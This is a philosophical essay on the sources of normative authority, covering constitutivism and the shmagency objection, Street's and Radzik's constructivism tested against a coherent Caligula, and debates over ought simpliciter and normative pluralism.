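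David Enoch challenged constitutivists in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagined someone who accepts that agents necessarily have a certain aim, such as constituting themselves as unified persons, but who doesn't care about being an agent. This person is happy to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim, and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. Enoch argued that the aim matters only if there is a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent. If there is such a reason, it can't come from the standards of agency, so constitutivism can't be a complete account of where authority comes from.

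The objection doesn't dispute any particular theory of action. It resembles McPherson's argument from schmess, but while Tomas can easily play schmess instead of chess, it isn't obvious that anyone could choose to be a shmagent.

### Can anyone ask the question from outside?

Korsgaard calls action our "plight", because choosing not to act is itself a choice. Silverstein finds this unconvincing, since people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. He grants that nobody can leave agency intentionally without performing one more action. But he also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, such as standing up, and this doesn't make the office inescapable.

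*Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) describes a different kind of inescapability. Playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to give it up are all exercises of agency, so agency covers more than any particular game. It is also "closed" under reflection. Tomas can stop playing chess while he considers whether he has any reason to play, but he has to exercise agency to consider whether he has any reason to be an agent, because asking for reasons and weighing them is what agents do. Ferrero concludes that a shmagent who demands a reason is already taking part in the practice he claims not to care about. A being who was truly indifferent to agency might make the same sounds, but it wouldn't be asking for a reason.

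Enoch suggested that someone who can't leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly. Ferrero replies that this misuses the comparison with chess. If a gunman forces you to play chess, you might go through the motions without trying to win. But going through the motions is itself intentional, so you can't merely pretend to be an agent.

Velleman argued that the shmagent's question has no definite meaning until we know what would count as an answer. Similarly, we can't answer "How does one win?" without knowing which game the speaker means. If the shmagent is asking why he should *choose* agency, Velleman thought the standards of choice determine the answer. If he is asking why he should "shmoose" it, we don't know what he wants to be told.

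Paakkunainen objects that this assumes what Velleman needs to prove. The rules of chess determine how to win at chess, but not which move a player should make. If Tomas will lose his home unless he loses the match, he has an excellent reason to play badly. Velleman would have to show that asking "what should I do?" is more like asking how to win than asking which move to make. He can't show this just by pointing out that the question is about a choice.

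Silverstein distinguishes two questions the shmagent could be asking. One is whether an agent has reason to remain an agent. People face versions of this question all the time, such as whether to take a nap, have a third martini or throw themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. Silverstein thinks the constitutive standard of action settles such questions, even if the answer is sometimes to stop being an agent. Suppose that action aimed at pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately often get less of it, so the best way to meet the standard might be to suspend one's agency often. The standard's authority would not be in doubt, because the standard would still determine when to do so.

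The other question is whether something that isn't an agent has reason to become one. Silverstein argues that this idea makes no sense. He thinks it is absurd to say that sleeping people have a reason to wake up, because they can't wake up for a reason. On his view, only beings who can reason their way to an action can have reasons to act. Inventing the word "shmaction" doesn't show that shmagents have reasons to shmact, just as inventing "raction" wouldn't show that rocks have reasons to ract.

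Silverstein may be right about beings who can't reason their way to action, but his answer about agents is less convincing. That an agent is asking the question doesn't show that the standards of agency fully answer it, just as Tomas's playing chess doesn't show that only chess matters to his next move. Paakkunainen adds that a shmagent could still understand the question of whether *agents* have reason to be agents and take a theoretical interest in it, even though it would have no use for the answer.

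### A game that nobody can leave

Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, denied that his objection requires a real shmagent. He compared the objection to a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. Its author is inconsistent, but if the argument is sound, everyone else who writes such papers still has a problem. The question is therefore whether the standards of agency have authority without a reason to be an agent, whether or not anyone could stand outside agency and demand one.

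Enoch also described himself as a reluctant patriot. He thinks patriotism is morally unjustified, but the national anthem moves him and he can't help caring how his country does in the Davis Cup. His inability to stop caring doesn't settle whether he should. Paakkunainen illustrates the same point with a game of stealing food from children, which has its own standards for playing well. If the game's inventor can't stop playing, that doesn't give him a reason to steal food.

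These examples count strongly against the idea that being unable to leave a game gives you a reason to play it well. Ferrero can reply that they involve psychological compulsion, whereas agency is inescapable because people have to exercise it even to question it. This difference is real, since the patriot can step back from his feelings about tennis and assess them, but nobody can do that with all reasoning. Ferrero has also pointed out that Enoch gives no argument that agents lack reason to be agents by their own standards. But this shows only that Enoch hasn't refuted constitutivism, and it doesn't explain why a standard that people can't avoid using gives them reasons.

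Ferrero compares his argument to arguments against scepticism about the external world. Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that even if people have to believe something in order to think at all, it doesn't follow that the belief is true. Similarly, everyone who deliberates might have to treat a standard as giving them reasons even though it doesn't. Ferrero suspects that practical and theoretical scepticism may differ here. He also thinks that even the modest conclusion, that deliberators have to treat the standard this way, is quite strong, because it would mean that the sceptic couldn't persuade anyone who reasons correctly. That would be an important result, but an error theorist could accept it and still hold that no standard has authority.

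### What it is to be a reason

Paakkunainen thinks that both sides have paid too much attention to whether there is a reason to be an agent. Facts about agency could explain why certain considerations are reasons even if there is no further reason to be an agent, just as the arrangement of their particles can explain why a hundred balls are spherical even if the particles aren't spherical and there are no other spheres in the world.

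This is a good answer to Enoch's demand for a prior reason, but constitutivists still have to say how facts about agency explain reasons. Silverstein suggests that to be a reason is just to be suitably related to the aim of action. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a further norm that connects the two. On Michael Smith's more detailed account of this kind, the function of an agent is to realize desires, and you have reason to bring about what you would desire if you functioned perfectly as an agent. He also argues that perfectly functioning agents have certain desires that keep their minds coherent and dispose them to act in recognizably moral ways.

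Paakkunainen sketches another view, which starts from the idea that reasons are the considerations that good deliberation takes into account. If good deliberation is simply deliberation that meets the standards of agency, those standards determine what reasons people have. But a jewel thief can deliberate well *as a jewel thief* without deliberating well, because good thieves give weight to the wrong things. Constitutivists have to show that anyone who deliberates well as an agent also deliberates well without qualification. Paakkunainen recommends working out the standards of agency independently and then comparing them with our firmest judgments about reasons. If they matched closely, the best explanation might be that deliberating well and exercising agency well are the same thing.

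This is a fair test, but it gives constitutivism a different basis. The original promise was that a norm would need no support because nobody could act without being subject to it. Now the norm gets its support from judgments about reasons that people already accept, and its inescapability matters much less.

A normative realist could also explain the match by saying that agents are beings who respond to reasons that exist independently of agency. Paakkunainen requires constitutivists to rule out this explanation by giving an account of agency that doesn't presuppose any reasons. Such an account is hard to give. Ferrero describes agency as the capacity to act in response to one's appreciation of reasons and to ask for and give such reasons. This description helps him show that nobody can question agency from outside it, but it relies on the idea of a reason, which constitutivists are trying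 to explain.

### Thin and rich agency

Evan Tiffany's *Why Be an Agent?* (2012) defends Enoch's conclusion differently. Enoch thought his objection worked whatever the constitutive features of agency turned out to be, while Tiffany's challenge depends on how much a theory builds into agency. If a theory builds in very little, agency may be inescapable, but few norms follow from it. More norms follow from a richer account, but people can then ask why they should be agents of that kind.

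Ferrero's argument shows at most that anyone who asks for a reason is already weighing reasons. This requires so little that even Jo, who is working out the most violent way to murder Jay, does it. James Dreier proposes a slightly richer standard, on which agents are disposed to follow a rule of taking what they accept as the means to their desired ends. By this rule Jo should use a cleaver, so giving the rule authority would bring back the problem of bootstrapping.

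Velleman's aim of self-understanding might rule out more, but it is also easier to do without. Suppose Piotr, a cautious accountant, is thinking about buying a motorcycle but can't make sense of doing so, given the kind of person he is. He considers the cost and the danger, decides that the thrill is worth it, and buys it. Velleman could say that Piotr does understand what he is doing, since people often want excitement. But if it is that easy to make sense of an action, the aim excludes very little. Velleman could instead say that Piotr isn't fully acting. Piotr could then ask why he should care about fully acting. He would be asking as someone who can weigh reasons and act on them, so Ferrero's reply, which works against someone who claims to stand outside all reasoning, doesn't work against him.

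Silverstein would object that if Piotr acts for reasons without aiming at self-understanding, then Velleman's theory of action is false, and Enoch promised not to dispute such theories. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but constitutivists can't assume the theory when the question is whether the agency it describes is inescapable. They have to show that Piotr couldn't have weighed the thrill against the danger without aiming at self-understanding.

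If they can't show this, the argument for authority uses "agent" in two senses. In the claim that a standard is constitutive of action, "agent" means someone who aims at self-understanding or unity, but in the claim that nobody can decide what to do without being an agent, it means only someone who weighs reasons. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* considers whether every constitutive argument must either equivocate like this or be trivial. Elijah Millgram's "pluralism about action", roughly the view that there is more than one kind of thing that action can be, seems to imply that they must. But one would need to establish pluralism first, and a constitutivist can still hope to derive rich agency from thin agency.

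Korsgaard attempts this with her argument about impulses. Tomas plausibly can't decide between his impulses unless he is something more than the strongest of them, but this seems to require only enough unity to make the decision in front of him. People who are inconsistent from one week to the next can still decide what to have for lunch. In 2009, Ferrero set aside the problem of deriving substantive norms. He has since called the worry about thin agency very serious and admitted that he has no ready answer to it.

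The same problem affects attempts to explain the authority of coherence in this way. Worsnip claims that his condition on intending an end is constitutive of intention, but Maya could meet it and still fail to register for the exam. On Finlay's stricter view, she then doesn't intend to go to medical school. But we could say that she "shmintends" to go, meaning that she buys the textbooks and tells her parents her plans but does nothing about the exam. She is still an agent, and she can ask what is wrong with shmintending. A good answer would be that it is unlikely to get her into medical school, but that is a reason against shmintending only if she has some reason to go.

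Michael Bratman makes the more limited claim that the norms of planning have authority only for people who have a reason to govern their own lives. But the ability to plan also makes it possible to carry out long projects and act together with other people, so anyone who rejects the norms of planning has to give up a great deal else. This is a better reply to most sceptics than telling them their question makes no sense. Tomas would lose very little if he gave up chess, but he would lose most of what he cares about if he gave up planning. That is an excellent reason for him to keep planning, but it comes from what he cares about and not from the form of the norms.

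## A coherent Caligula

If reasons in general come from what people care about, as Tomas's reason to keep planning does, someone who cares only about making others suffer has reasons of the same kind. Allan Gibbard introduced such a person into metaethics in 1990 and named him after Caligula, the notoriously cruel Roman emperor. The real emperor presumably also wanted to be loved and to stay alive, which gave him plenty of reasons to be less cruel, but the Caligula of the example wants only to maximize other people's suffering. He knows all the relevant facts, takes the means to his ends and has probabilistically coherent credences. He approves of his values on reflection, and further reflection would not change his mind.

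Caligula therefore meets every coherence requirement, unlike Jo with her unused cleaver. By the standard of maximizing suffering, he trivially ought to torture people, just as visitors to Lyra's treehouse ought to wear hats by the standard of her club. The dispute is about whether he robustly ought to torture them. If norms get their authority over a person by fitting that person's own standpoint, it seems he robustly ought to.

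In *Demystifying Normativity*, Gerritsen (2022) explains why philosophers might still be drawn to theories of this kind. Many think authority would have to be unlike anything in the natural world, so they either accept that such strange properties exist or conclude that nobody really ought to do anything. We can avoid both conclusions if people's own commitments can explain why some norms have authority over them.

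### Reasons by one's own lights

Sharon Street's Humean constructivism is one of the best-developed theories of this kind. Constructivists think that normative truths depend on the standpoint of people who deliberate. Under Street's 2008 definition, something is a reason for a person when the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the person's other judgments about reasons (quoted in Guardo, *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*).

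Selim Berker's seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) reconstructs how this scrutiny works. Suppose Carla judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and that she can do so only by plane. Street thinks Carla cannot also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. If she said she had no such reason, we should doubt that she thought she had to get to Rome. On Street's view, this constraint is part of what it is to judge that one has a reason, not a rule that Carla might break.

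Now suppose Carla wrongly believes a train would be fast enough. Her judgment about Rome, together with the facts about trains, still implies that she has a reason to get on a plane. Street concludes that Carla has this reason by her own lights, and therefore has it, even though she is unaware of it. On Street's view, then, people can be wrong about their reasons.

One person's judgments can also conflict. Berker's example is Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street holds that the judgment more deeply Beth's should take priority, and that a judgment's depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is among her other judgments. Beth presumably cares more about her life than about the chili, so she shouldn't eat it.

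The same procedure applies to Caligula. If closing the granaries would cause the most suffering, he has conclusive reason to close them. He could be wrong about the effect, since people might have hidden enough grain to get through the winter, but he can't be wrong to value their suffering, because none of his other judgments count against it.

The formal part of Street's theory, the relation between a person's judgments, is the same for Caligula as for a devoted nurse. They have different reasons because they start with different values, and someone who valued nothing would have no reasons.

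### A meat-eater who endorses being vegan

Linda Radzik's dissertation *The Nature of Normativity* (1997) reaches a similar view through a different argument. She observes that someone can know that stealing is immoral and still wonder whether to steal, or feel strongly moved to be honest without being convinced there is good reason to be. On her account, a norm has authority over a person if and only if it is justified for them in a thoroughgoing sense, which she calls "justification simpliciter".

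This leads to a regress, because one can ask what justifies whatever justifies the norm. The same problem arises for beliefs. Foundationalists end the regress with beliefs that need no support from others, externalists appeal to something outside the believer's perspective, and coherentists let beliefs support each other. Radzik argues that only coherentism works for norms. On her version, a person is justified in accepting a norm as a guide to action if and only if she can reflectively endorse both the norm and her own practices of endorsement.

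Suppose Hanna eats meat most days and is considering a norm against eating animal products. She thinks about how farms treat animals, about her health, and about how much she would miss cheese, and she endorses the norm. She may still order a burger that evening, but Radzik's test concerns what she can endorse, not what she does.

Hanna then has to consider how she came to endorse the norm. She read about farming and asked herself whether her enjoyment was worth the animals' suffering. If she approves of settling questions this way, the norm has authority over her, and she was wrong to order the burger. But suppose she notices that she always endorses whatever her most confident friend endorses, and thinks this is a poor way to decide how to live. Then she isn't justified in accepting the norm, even though she still endorses it.

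This test doesn't depend on the norm being about food, so it is formal in the same way as Street's. Hanna's concern for animals isn't formal. A neighbour who reflected just as carefully but didn't care about animals might be unable to endorse the norm, in which case it would have no authority over him. Caligula seems to pass the test as easily as Hanna, since he endorses torture and also approves of deciding what to endorse by how much suffering it would cause.

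### Accepting the verdict

Street accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Other people's values still give them excellent reasons to stop him, so her view doesn't imply that anyone should excuse him or leave him alone. Street also thinks the alternatives are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports that she thinks philosophers are forced into Humean constructivism because realism is untenable and Kantian constructivism fails.

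In a 2009 paper, Street also tried to make coherent eccentrics seem less obviously mistaken by imagining them in detail. One is Parfit's man who cares about his pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. In Street's version, the man's psychology changes every Tuesday, so he feels as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. His indifference then seems reasonable enough.

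Richard Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this changes the example, because the man no longer suffers on Tuesdays in the ordinary way. Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, with brainwashing to make him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

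Street's method is even less likely to help with Caligula. Details about the Tuesday man's mind can change how much he suffers, but no detail about Caligula's mind makes his victims suffer less. Anyone who thinks the victims' pain gives Caligula a reason to stop will probably still think so, however vividly they imagine his inner life.

A reader might also worry that if Caligula has no reason to be kind, our own reasons to be kind are a matter of luck. Street compares moral commitment to love. You might have loved someone else if your life had gone differently, but this doesn't weaken your love. Bratman objected that love's power to motivate us is different from its authority. This is a good objection, since Enoch's reluctant patriot also can't help caring about tennis. But Street needs the comparison only to show that a commitment can be contingent without being weak, which it does, and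 not to show that love has authority.

Other Humeans have tried to avoid the verdict. James Lenman thinks that deliberation within a community should rule out torture for fun, and Dale Dorsey (2018) derives some universal reasons from values that human beings share. These proposals give a more comfortable answer about Caligula only by judging him by something other than his own attitudes. He can agree that a community would reject his values, or that they are abnormal for a human being, and still ask why that should matter to him.

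### Does valuing anything commit you to valuing others?

Kantian constructivists hope to show that Caligula can't be coherent. Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must value humanity, by which she means the capacity for rational choice. Applied to Caligula, her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Caligula takes other people's suffering to be worth pursuing.
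2. His ends have value only because he confers it on them by rational choice.
3. He must therefore value his own humanity, since the value of all his ends depends on it.
4. He has no ground for valuing humanity only in himself, so he must value it in his victims too.

If this argument works, Caligula commits himself to something inconsistent with torturing people whenever he values anything, even torture. We could then condemn him by his own values without appealing to ours, and morality would have authority over him because of the form of valuing.

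Humeans deny the step from valuing something to valuing humanity. Even if Caligula's ends have value only because he can choose rationally, that capacity need not be valuable itself. Likewise, vaccines are valuable only because there are diseases, but nobody has to value diseases. Caligula might also value his capacity for choice only as a tool, like his whips. He could even be glad that his victims have the same capacity, because it gives him more ways to make them suffer.

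Korsgaard replies that such objections fail if some principles are constitutive of rational activity. Her reply therefore depends on what agency requires, but her argument about impulses seems to show only that agents need some unity, and Caligula has more unity than most people. Kenneth Walden describes one side of this dispute as appealing to "practical reason as such", a generic capacity that all deliberators share, but Caligula has this capacity too and seems to use it well.

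Street has since explored a different way to reach a universal ethics. She suggests that every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss, and that an ethics of compassion, drawn partly from Buddhism, might solve it. A person who identifies with a standpoint of pure awareness rather than with a particular life is no longer vulnerable to loss. Even Caligula has something to lose, so he might have a reason to adopt this standpoint. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that such an impersonal standpoint would alienate people from their own lives, and Caligula could prefer to keep his attachments and risk losing them.

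### Coherent and still wrong

A thoughtful person might think, after reflection, "My values fit together, but they may still be wrong." It seems Caligula ought to have this thought. Yet if reasons are whatever follows from a person's own judgments, a fully coherent person's values apparently cannot be wrong.

Street can explain much of the thought's appeal. No actual person is fully coherent, and people are often wrong about the facts, about what their values imply and about which of their values are deepest. So it is sensible for Hanna or Beth to doubt her conclusions. But this doesn't cover someone who wonders whether even their deepest values are mistaken in a way that no further reflection would reveal.

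Street argues that realists should find that further doubt overwhelming. There are countless coherent sets of values, including those of Caligula and of someone who thinks nothing matters except counting blades of grass. If the truth about reasons is independent of all of them, having the right values is like winning a lottery, and we have probably lost and are "hopeless at recognizing" the truth.

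Chappell's post *moral lottery* (2011) challenges the comparison. We know that every ticket in a lottery has the same chance of winning because we know how the lottery works, but we have no such reason to think that every possible set of values is equally likely to be correct. A realist can reasonably think it far more likely that suffering is bad than that counting grass is all that matters. Caligula, however, can defend his own values in the same way and with the same confidence. Realists have to admit that he couldn't discover his mistake by reflecting, and that they couldn't either if the mistake were theirs.

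That admission is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the thought is confused. At most, Street's argument shows that people who take it seriously should be less sure of their values. Radzik's test leaves a little more room for doubt, since Hanna can endorse a norm and still distrust the way she came to endorse it. But if she trusts that process, she can raise the doubt again by asking whether her trust is misplaced.

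### Someone who rejects coherence

Nadia has thought hard about how to live and come to distrust coherence. She thinks that people do terrible things when they make all their values fit one system, and that it is wiser to respond to each situation as it strikes her. If authority comes from what people accept on reflection, it seems strange to judge her reasons by a standard she has rejected on reflection.

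Street replies that Nadia doesn't have to value coherence. She can refuse to organize her values into a system, but she can't judge that she must get to Rome while denying, in full awareness, that she has any reason to take the only way there. This is a good answer if Nadia claims to reject every connection between her judgments. It is less convincing about conflicts like Beth's. Nadia might think that small pleasures should sometimes take priority over her most central commitments, and still have values. Street could count this as one more of Nadia's judgments, but if that judgment's weight depends on how deeply Nadia holds it, Street is still using the rule that Nadia rejects.

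Radzik has an easier answer, because Nadia may be able to endorse both her norms and her habit of deciding case by case. But suppose Nadia also concludes that reflection corrupts good instincts. She then can't endorse her practice of endorsing norms on reflection, so no norm passes the test for her, not even the norm of trusting her instincts. Radzik could accept this result and say that someone who trusts no way of assessing norms isn't justified in accepting any. Nadia would answer that she was never looking for that kind of justification.

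### What supports the test

Berker asks what entitles Street to move from "by her own lights, Carla has a reason to get on a plane" to "Carla has a reason to get on a plane". He thinks this step needs a substantive normative assumption, even if everything before it follows from what it is to make a judgment about reasons. To show this, he considers judgments about other people. Suppose Caligula judges that his guard has conclusive reason to cause a famine, and that the guard can do this only by closing the granaries. By Caligula's lights, the guard has a reason to close them, but it obviously doesn't follow that the guard has such a reason.

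Street answers a related worry by saying that we are asking about the agent's *own* reasons, and that a person should be identified, in an important sense, with the values she holds most strongly and centrally. This explains why Caligula's judgments don't settle what reasons the guard has. Berker replies that it is still a substantive assumption that people's identities determine their reasons. He seems to be right, since a realist can agree that Caligula is deeply cruel and deny that this gives him any reason to be cruel. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, also argues that Street's theory requires substantive normative assumptions.

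One could reply that nobody can defend the most basic standards of reasoning without using them. Onora O'Neill, a Kantian constructivist, accepts that any vindication of them must be circular. Similarly, Hanna can apply Radzik's test to itself and find that she approves of deciding by reflective endorsement. But this kind of support is easy to get, since Caligula approves of his way of deciding too, and a rule to follow that very rule would also support itself.

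Street would do better to say that being a reason *just is* following from a person's own judgments, as heat just is the motion of molecules. Such an identity doesn't need a further norm to connect the two, as Silverstein pointed out about reasons and the aim of action. But we accept the identity about heat because it explains so much of what we already knew about hot things. Street's account would have to explain our beliefs about reasons equally well, including most people's belief that Caligula has a reason to stop.

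## A choice between helping and taking the money

People who say that Caligula really ought to stop assume they know what "really ought" means. Caligula cares about only one thing, so he never has to choose between standards. Most people accept several standards, and they seem to rely on an authoritative ought when two conflict. *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* (McPherson 2017) gives an example called Sticky Situation. You conclude that morality requires you to stay and help, while prudence requires you to take the money and run. You are torn, and you ask yourself what you ought to do, given all this.

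McPherson doesn't give the details, but the case could be one where you are the only witness to an accident on a quiet road. The driver is hurt, a bag of untraceable cash has fallen out of the car, and you can keep the cash only if you leave before anyone else arrives.

You want an answer that settles what to do. You have already concluded that you morally ought to stay, so you aren't asking what you morally ought to do, and you aren't asking what you prudentially ought to do either. You could ask what would be honourable, but the answer would only give you one more consideration to weigh. It seems that only an ought simpliciter could settle the matter.

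McPherson finds the same "ought" in a more general debate. Moral rationalists hold that when morality and prudence conflict, people ought to do what morality requires. This would be trivially true if the "ought" were moral and trivially false if it were prudential. Yet their view seems to be a substantive claim that people can reasonably dispute.

Normative pluralists deny that there is an ought simpliciter. *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False* (Case 2016) defines their view as a combination of three claims: there are several irreducible normative domains, such as morality and self-interest; these domains can conflict; and no further domain has the authority to decide between them. On this view, if you morally ought to stay and prudentially ought to leave, there is no further fact about what you just plain ought to do.

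### But should I do it?

Woods argues that people already have the idea of an ought simpliciter, and illustrates this with a series of questions:

- Morality favours doing it, but should I do it?
- Morality and prudence favour doing it, but should I do it?
- Morality, prudence and etiquette favour doing it, but should I do it?

Each question seems reasonable, however many standards we add. Woods concludes that "should" expresses the idea of what one has most reason to do, and that this idea isn't just another standard on the list. If we turned it into a standard called "practicality", we could sensibly ask why we should do what practicality favours. But it seems incoherent to ask, "Why should I do what I have most reason to do?"

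The series doesn't show that all these questions are about the same ought, just as the fact that every whole number has a larger one doesn't show that some number is larger than all the others. Someone who asks whether to do what morality and prudence favour might be wondering about etiquette, and someone who asks the next question might be wondering about their ambitions. The series supports Woods only if the question still makes sense once the list includes every standard the person could have in mind. It arguably does, but a sceptic can say that the person then wants encouragement, not a fact.

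Easy conflicts provide better evidence. Suppose you can save a drowning child only by ruining your shoes, and you would gain nothing from the rescue. Morality requires you to wade in, and prudence favours keeping your shoes dry. Nearly everyone would find it obvious that you ought to save the child, and they wouldn't just mean morally. But a pluralist has to say there is no overall answer, exactly as in Sticky Situation. Woods thinks that without an ought simpliciter, it is nearly impossible to explain why such conflicts seem easy, and credits Dale Dorsey with a compelling 2013 version of this argument. Case also mentions an influential argument against pluralism from comparisons between "notable" and "nominal" considerations, which Ruth Chang has surveyed.

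Pluralists can answer that almost everyone cares much more about a child's life than about shoes. Woods expects any such explanation to turn into an account of the ought simpliciter. For example, if saving the child should take priority because it has more value, then value determines what people have most reason to do. But Woods's objection applies only to explanations of why the child *should* take priority. What people care about can explain why they choose the child and find the choice easy, without any further ought. It doesn't explain why someone who let the child drown to save their shoes would seem to have got something wrong overall. Pluralists have to say that this person has made only a moral mistake, which is hard to believe.

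### A choice that isn't arbitrary

McPherson tries to explain the ought simpliciter without using an authoritative idea. The account begins with what you are trying to do when you ask your question at the roadside. You could flip a coin, simply pick morality, or ignore both standards and look for a beer. Each of these would be a choice, but not the kind you were trying to make. McPherson suggests that you were trying to choose non-arbitrarily.

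A choice is arbitrary if it depends on an arbitrary pick at some earlier stage. Zoe decides to leave because leaving is prudent, but she flipped a coin to decide whether to follow prudence. Yan resolves the conflict by appealing to etiquette, but he picked etiquette for no reason. A choice is also arbitrary if the person ignores a relevant conflict between standards. Suppose Zoe instead decides to follow prudence because following prudence is always prudent. She has overlooked the possibility that following morality is always moral. Once she notices this, she needs another basis for choosing between them.

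McPherson then distinguishes choosing correctly from choosing successfully. Someone who adds 17 and 34 might make two errors and still get 51. They have succeeded in finding the sum without adding correctly. Likewise, you might decide to help the driver because of a bad argument when a good one would have led to the same decision. It would be perverse to say you failed to do what you ought to do. So McPherson defines the ought simpliciter by success. You ought simpliciter to do something in a situation if and only if success in choosing non-arbitrarily about that situation requires it.

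The definition also has to cover people who act without reflecting. They may seem to fall outside it, just as the rules of chess don't apply to someone who is only tidying the board. McPherson replies that a standard's authority consists in being the standard to appeal to in non-arbitrary choice, not in its grip on a particular person, so it can have authority even if nobody is currently choosing in this way. The answer also doesn't depend on when you ask. If you took the money and now wonder in jail whether you should have stayed, a successful answer has to match the one you would have reached at the roadside.

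The account uses a constitutive standard, but McPherson agrees with Enoch that being inescapable wouldn't give a standard authority. McPherson thinks non-arbitrary choice matters because questions about the relative authority of standards arise in that context. Unlike Korsgaard, McPherson doesn't try to derive particular norms from the nature of the activity, so the account doesn't settle whether you should help the driver.

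### Looking for a standard of success

McPherson is optimistic that people can succeed in choosing non-arbitrarily, but doesn't argue for this and acknowledges that it might be impossible. McPherson also points out that an error theorist could use the account. If judgments about what people ought simpliciter to do presuppose a standard of success for non-arbitrary choice, and there is no such standard, then all these judgments are mistaken.

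Someone might doubt that any norm has the authority to settle this choice. Suppose you stay because the driver's life matters more than your money. A defender of prudence can ask why it should matter more *to you*. You might give a further reason, but eventually you will run out, and a sceptic will say that you chose arbitrarily where to stop. McPherson suggests that the authoritative norms might be a distinctive part of the structure of reality, so that following them wouldn't be arbitrary. That would distinguish them from other norms, but one can ask why this distinction should settle whether to help someone, as one can with the proposal that facts about reasons lie outside the natural world.

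There might also be several slightly different ideas of arbitrariness, which agree about coin flips but disagree about harder examples. McPherson argues that if the choice between these ideas were itself arbitrary, none of them would be what we mean by non-arbitrariness, and the idea of an ought simpliciter would then probably apply to nothing. So the account works only if reality singles out one standard of success.

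Another worry is that someone might understand the account perfectly but not care about avoiding arbitrariness, and so be happy to flip a coin. McPherson accepts that such a person could be coherent, since the account defines authority without claiming that everyone cares about it. That is reasonable for a definition, because someone can know that an argument is invalid without caring. But it leaves the coin-flipper with little reason to reconsider. Suppose the coin comes up tails and they leave the driver on the road. On McPherson's account, saying that they ought to have stayed means that staying was necessary to succeed at something they weren't attempting. The coin-flipper could dismiss that requirement, just as Sarasdat was right to ignore what success at chess required when the hall was on fire.

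McPherson can reply that you, unlike the coin-flipper, are trying to choose non-arbitrarily when you ask your question. The account therefore explains well what you are asking. People who expect authority to apply to the coin-flipper too will want more than this account provides.

### Copp's search for a supreme standard

David Copp argued in 1997 that no standard could do what an ought simpliciter is supposed to do. His example was Gyges, from Plato's *Republic*, who has a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges can kill the king and take his place with little risk, so he prudentially ought to do it and morally ought not to. Suppose that some standard S decides between morality and prudence. As Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, reconstructs the argument, S must then have more authority than any other standard. But the claim that it does is itself normative, so it must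 be made from some standard R. Copp's dilemma follows:

1. If R is the same standard as S, then S merely endorses itself. Prudence endorses itself too, so this doesn't show that S is supreme.
2. If R is a different standard and settles which standard to follow, then R has more authority than S, so S isn't supreme after all.

Owen McLeod questioned whether S and R compete, since S could be about how to act and R about how to justify S. But we would still have to explain R's authority, then the authority of whatever supports R, and so on. Brown reports that philosophers disagree about whether this regress is vicious. David Killoren thinks it need not be. But if every standard gets its authority from another, it is hard to see how any of them has authority in the first place.

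In *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, Baker agrees with Copp's conclusion but identifies a weakness in the argument. Copp assumes that if S is supreme, some standard must make it so, but S could be supreme without anything making it so. Someone who already accepts basic facts about reasons needs to assume little more to accept that the authority of those reasons is basic too. This reply works, so Copp has shown only that no standard can explain the supremacy of an ought simpliciter, not that such an ought is impossible. However, the reply leaves authority unexplained.

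In 2009, Copp distinguished standards by how they help alleviate what he called problems of normative governance. Morality might help people live together, while prudence might help each person provide for the future. Copp can then set aside a standard of expressing love for the moon, which doesn't help with any such problem. His account also makes it less surprising that there is no overall verdict on what Gyges should do, since standards that address different problems need not share a scale.

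But Case doubts that pluralists can explain why only some standards count without implying something about what people ought simpliciter to do. Copp can point to the problems his standards alleviate, but the rules of chess also help with the problem of organizing a certain kind of contest. If living together is a more important problem, one can ask by which standard.

### Supporters of different teams

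Tiffany, who argued that people can ask why they should be agents of a particular kind, defended a more permissive pluralism in 2007. On this "deflationary" view, any well-defined aim, institution or kind of value can be a source of reasons, so there are reasons of anarchy and rudeness just as there are reasons of law and etiquette. Psychology can study how people combine these reasons when they make decisions, but people can answer how they *should* combine them only from a particular standpoint, and any such answer can be criticized from another.

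Tiffany thinks people can still take sides. A hockey fan can support the Canucks over the Maple Leafs without thinking that some deep truth makes this the right choice. In the same way, you can be a committed supporter of morality, stay with the driver, and think badly of people who would have left.

Tiffany argues that people justify their actions by citing many unrelated things, including desires, laws and aesthetic values. Brown answers that reasons can come from different sources without being different kinds of reasons. For example, you may have duties to your friends because of your relationships with them, and a duty to help strangers that doesn't depend on any relationship. Even if nothing deeper unifies these duties, both are moral, and they can conflict within morality. Likewise, the driver's injuries and the money could both give you plain reasons. This answers the argument convincingly.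 But Tiffany also doubts that there is any non-arbitrary way to weigh such different reasons against each other. Tiffany asks people to justify McPherson's optimism, and Brown's answer doesn't do that.

Case objects that deflationary pluralism isn't really pluralism. If every coherent standard gives reasons of equal standing, there are unlimited reasons for and against everything, and nothing that happens can change what anyone has reason to do. Case compares this to Burmese independence activists who called each other "Thakin", or "master", a title British officers had insisted on. If everyone is a master, the title gives nobody authority over anyone else. Tiffany could instead say that only the standards a person supports give that person reasons. But then all reasons would come from the person's attitudes, which is a form of subjectivism, and Caligula's support for cruelty would give him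 reasons to be cruel.

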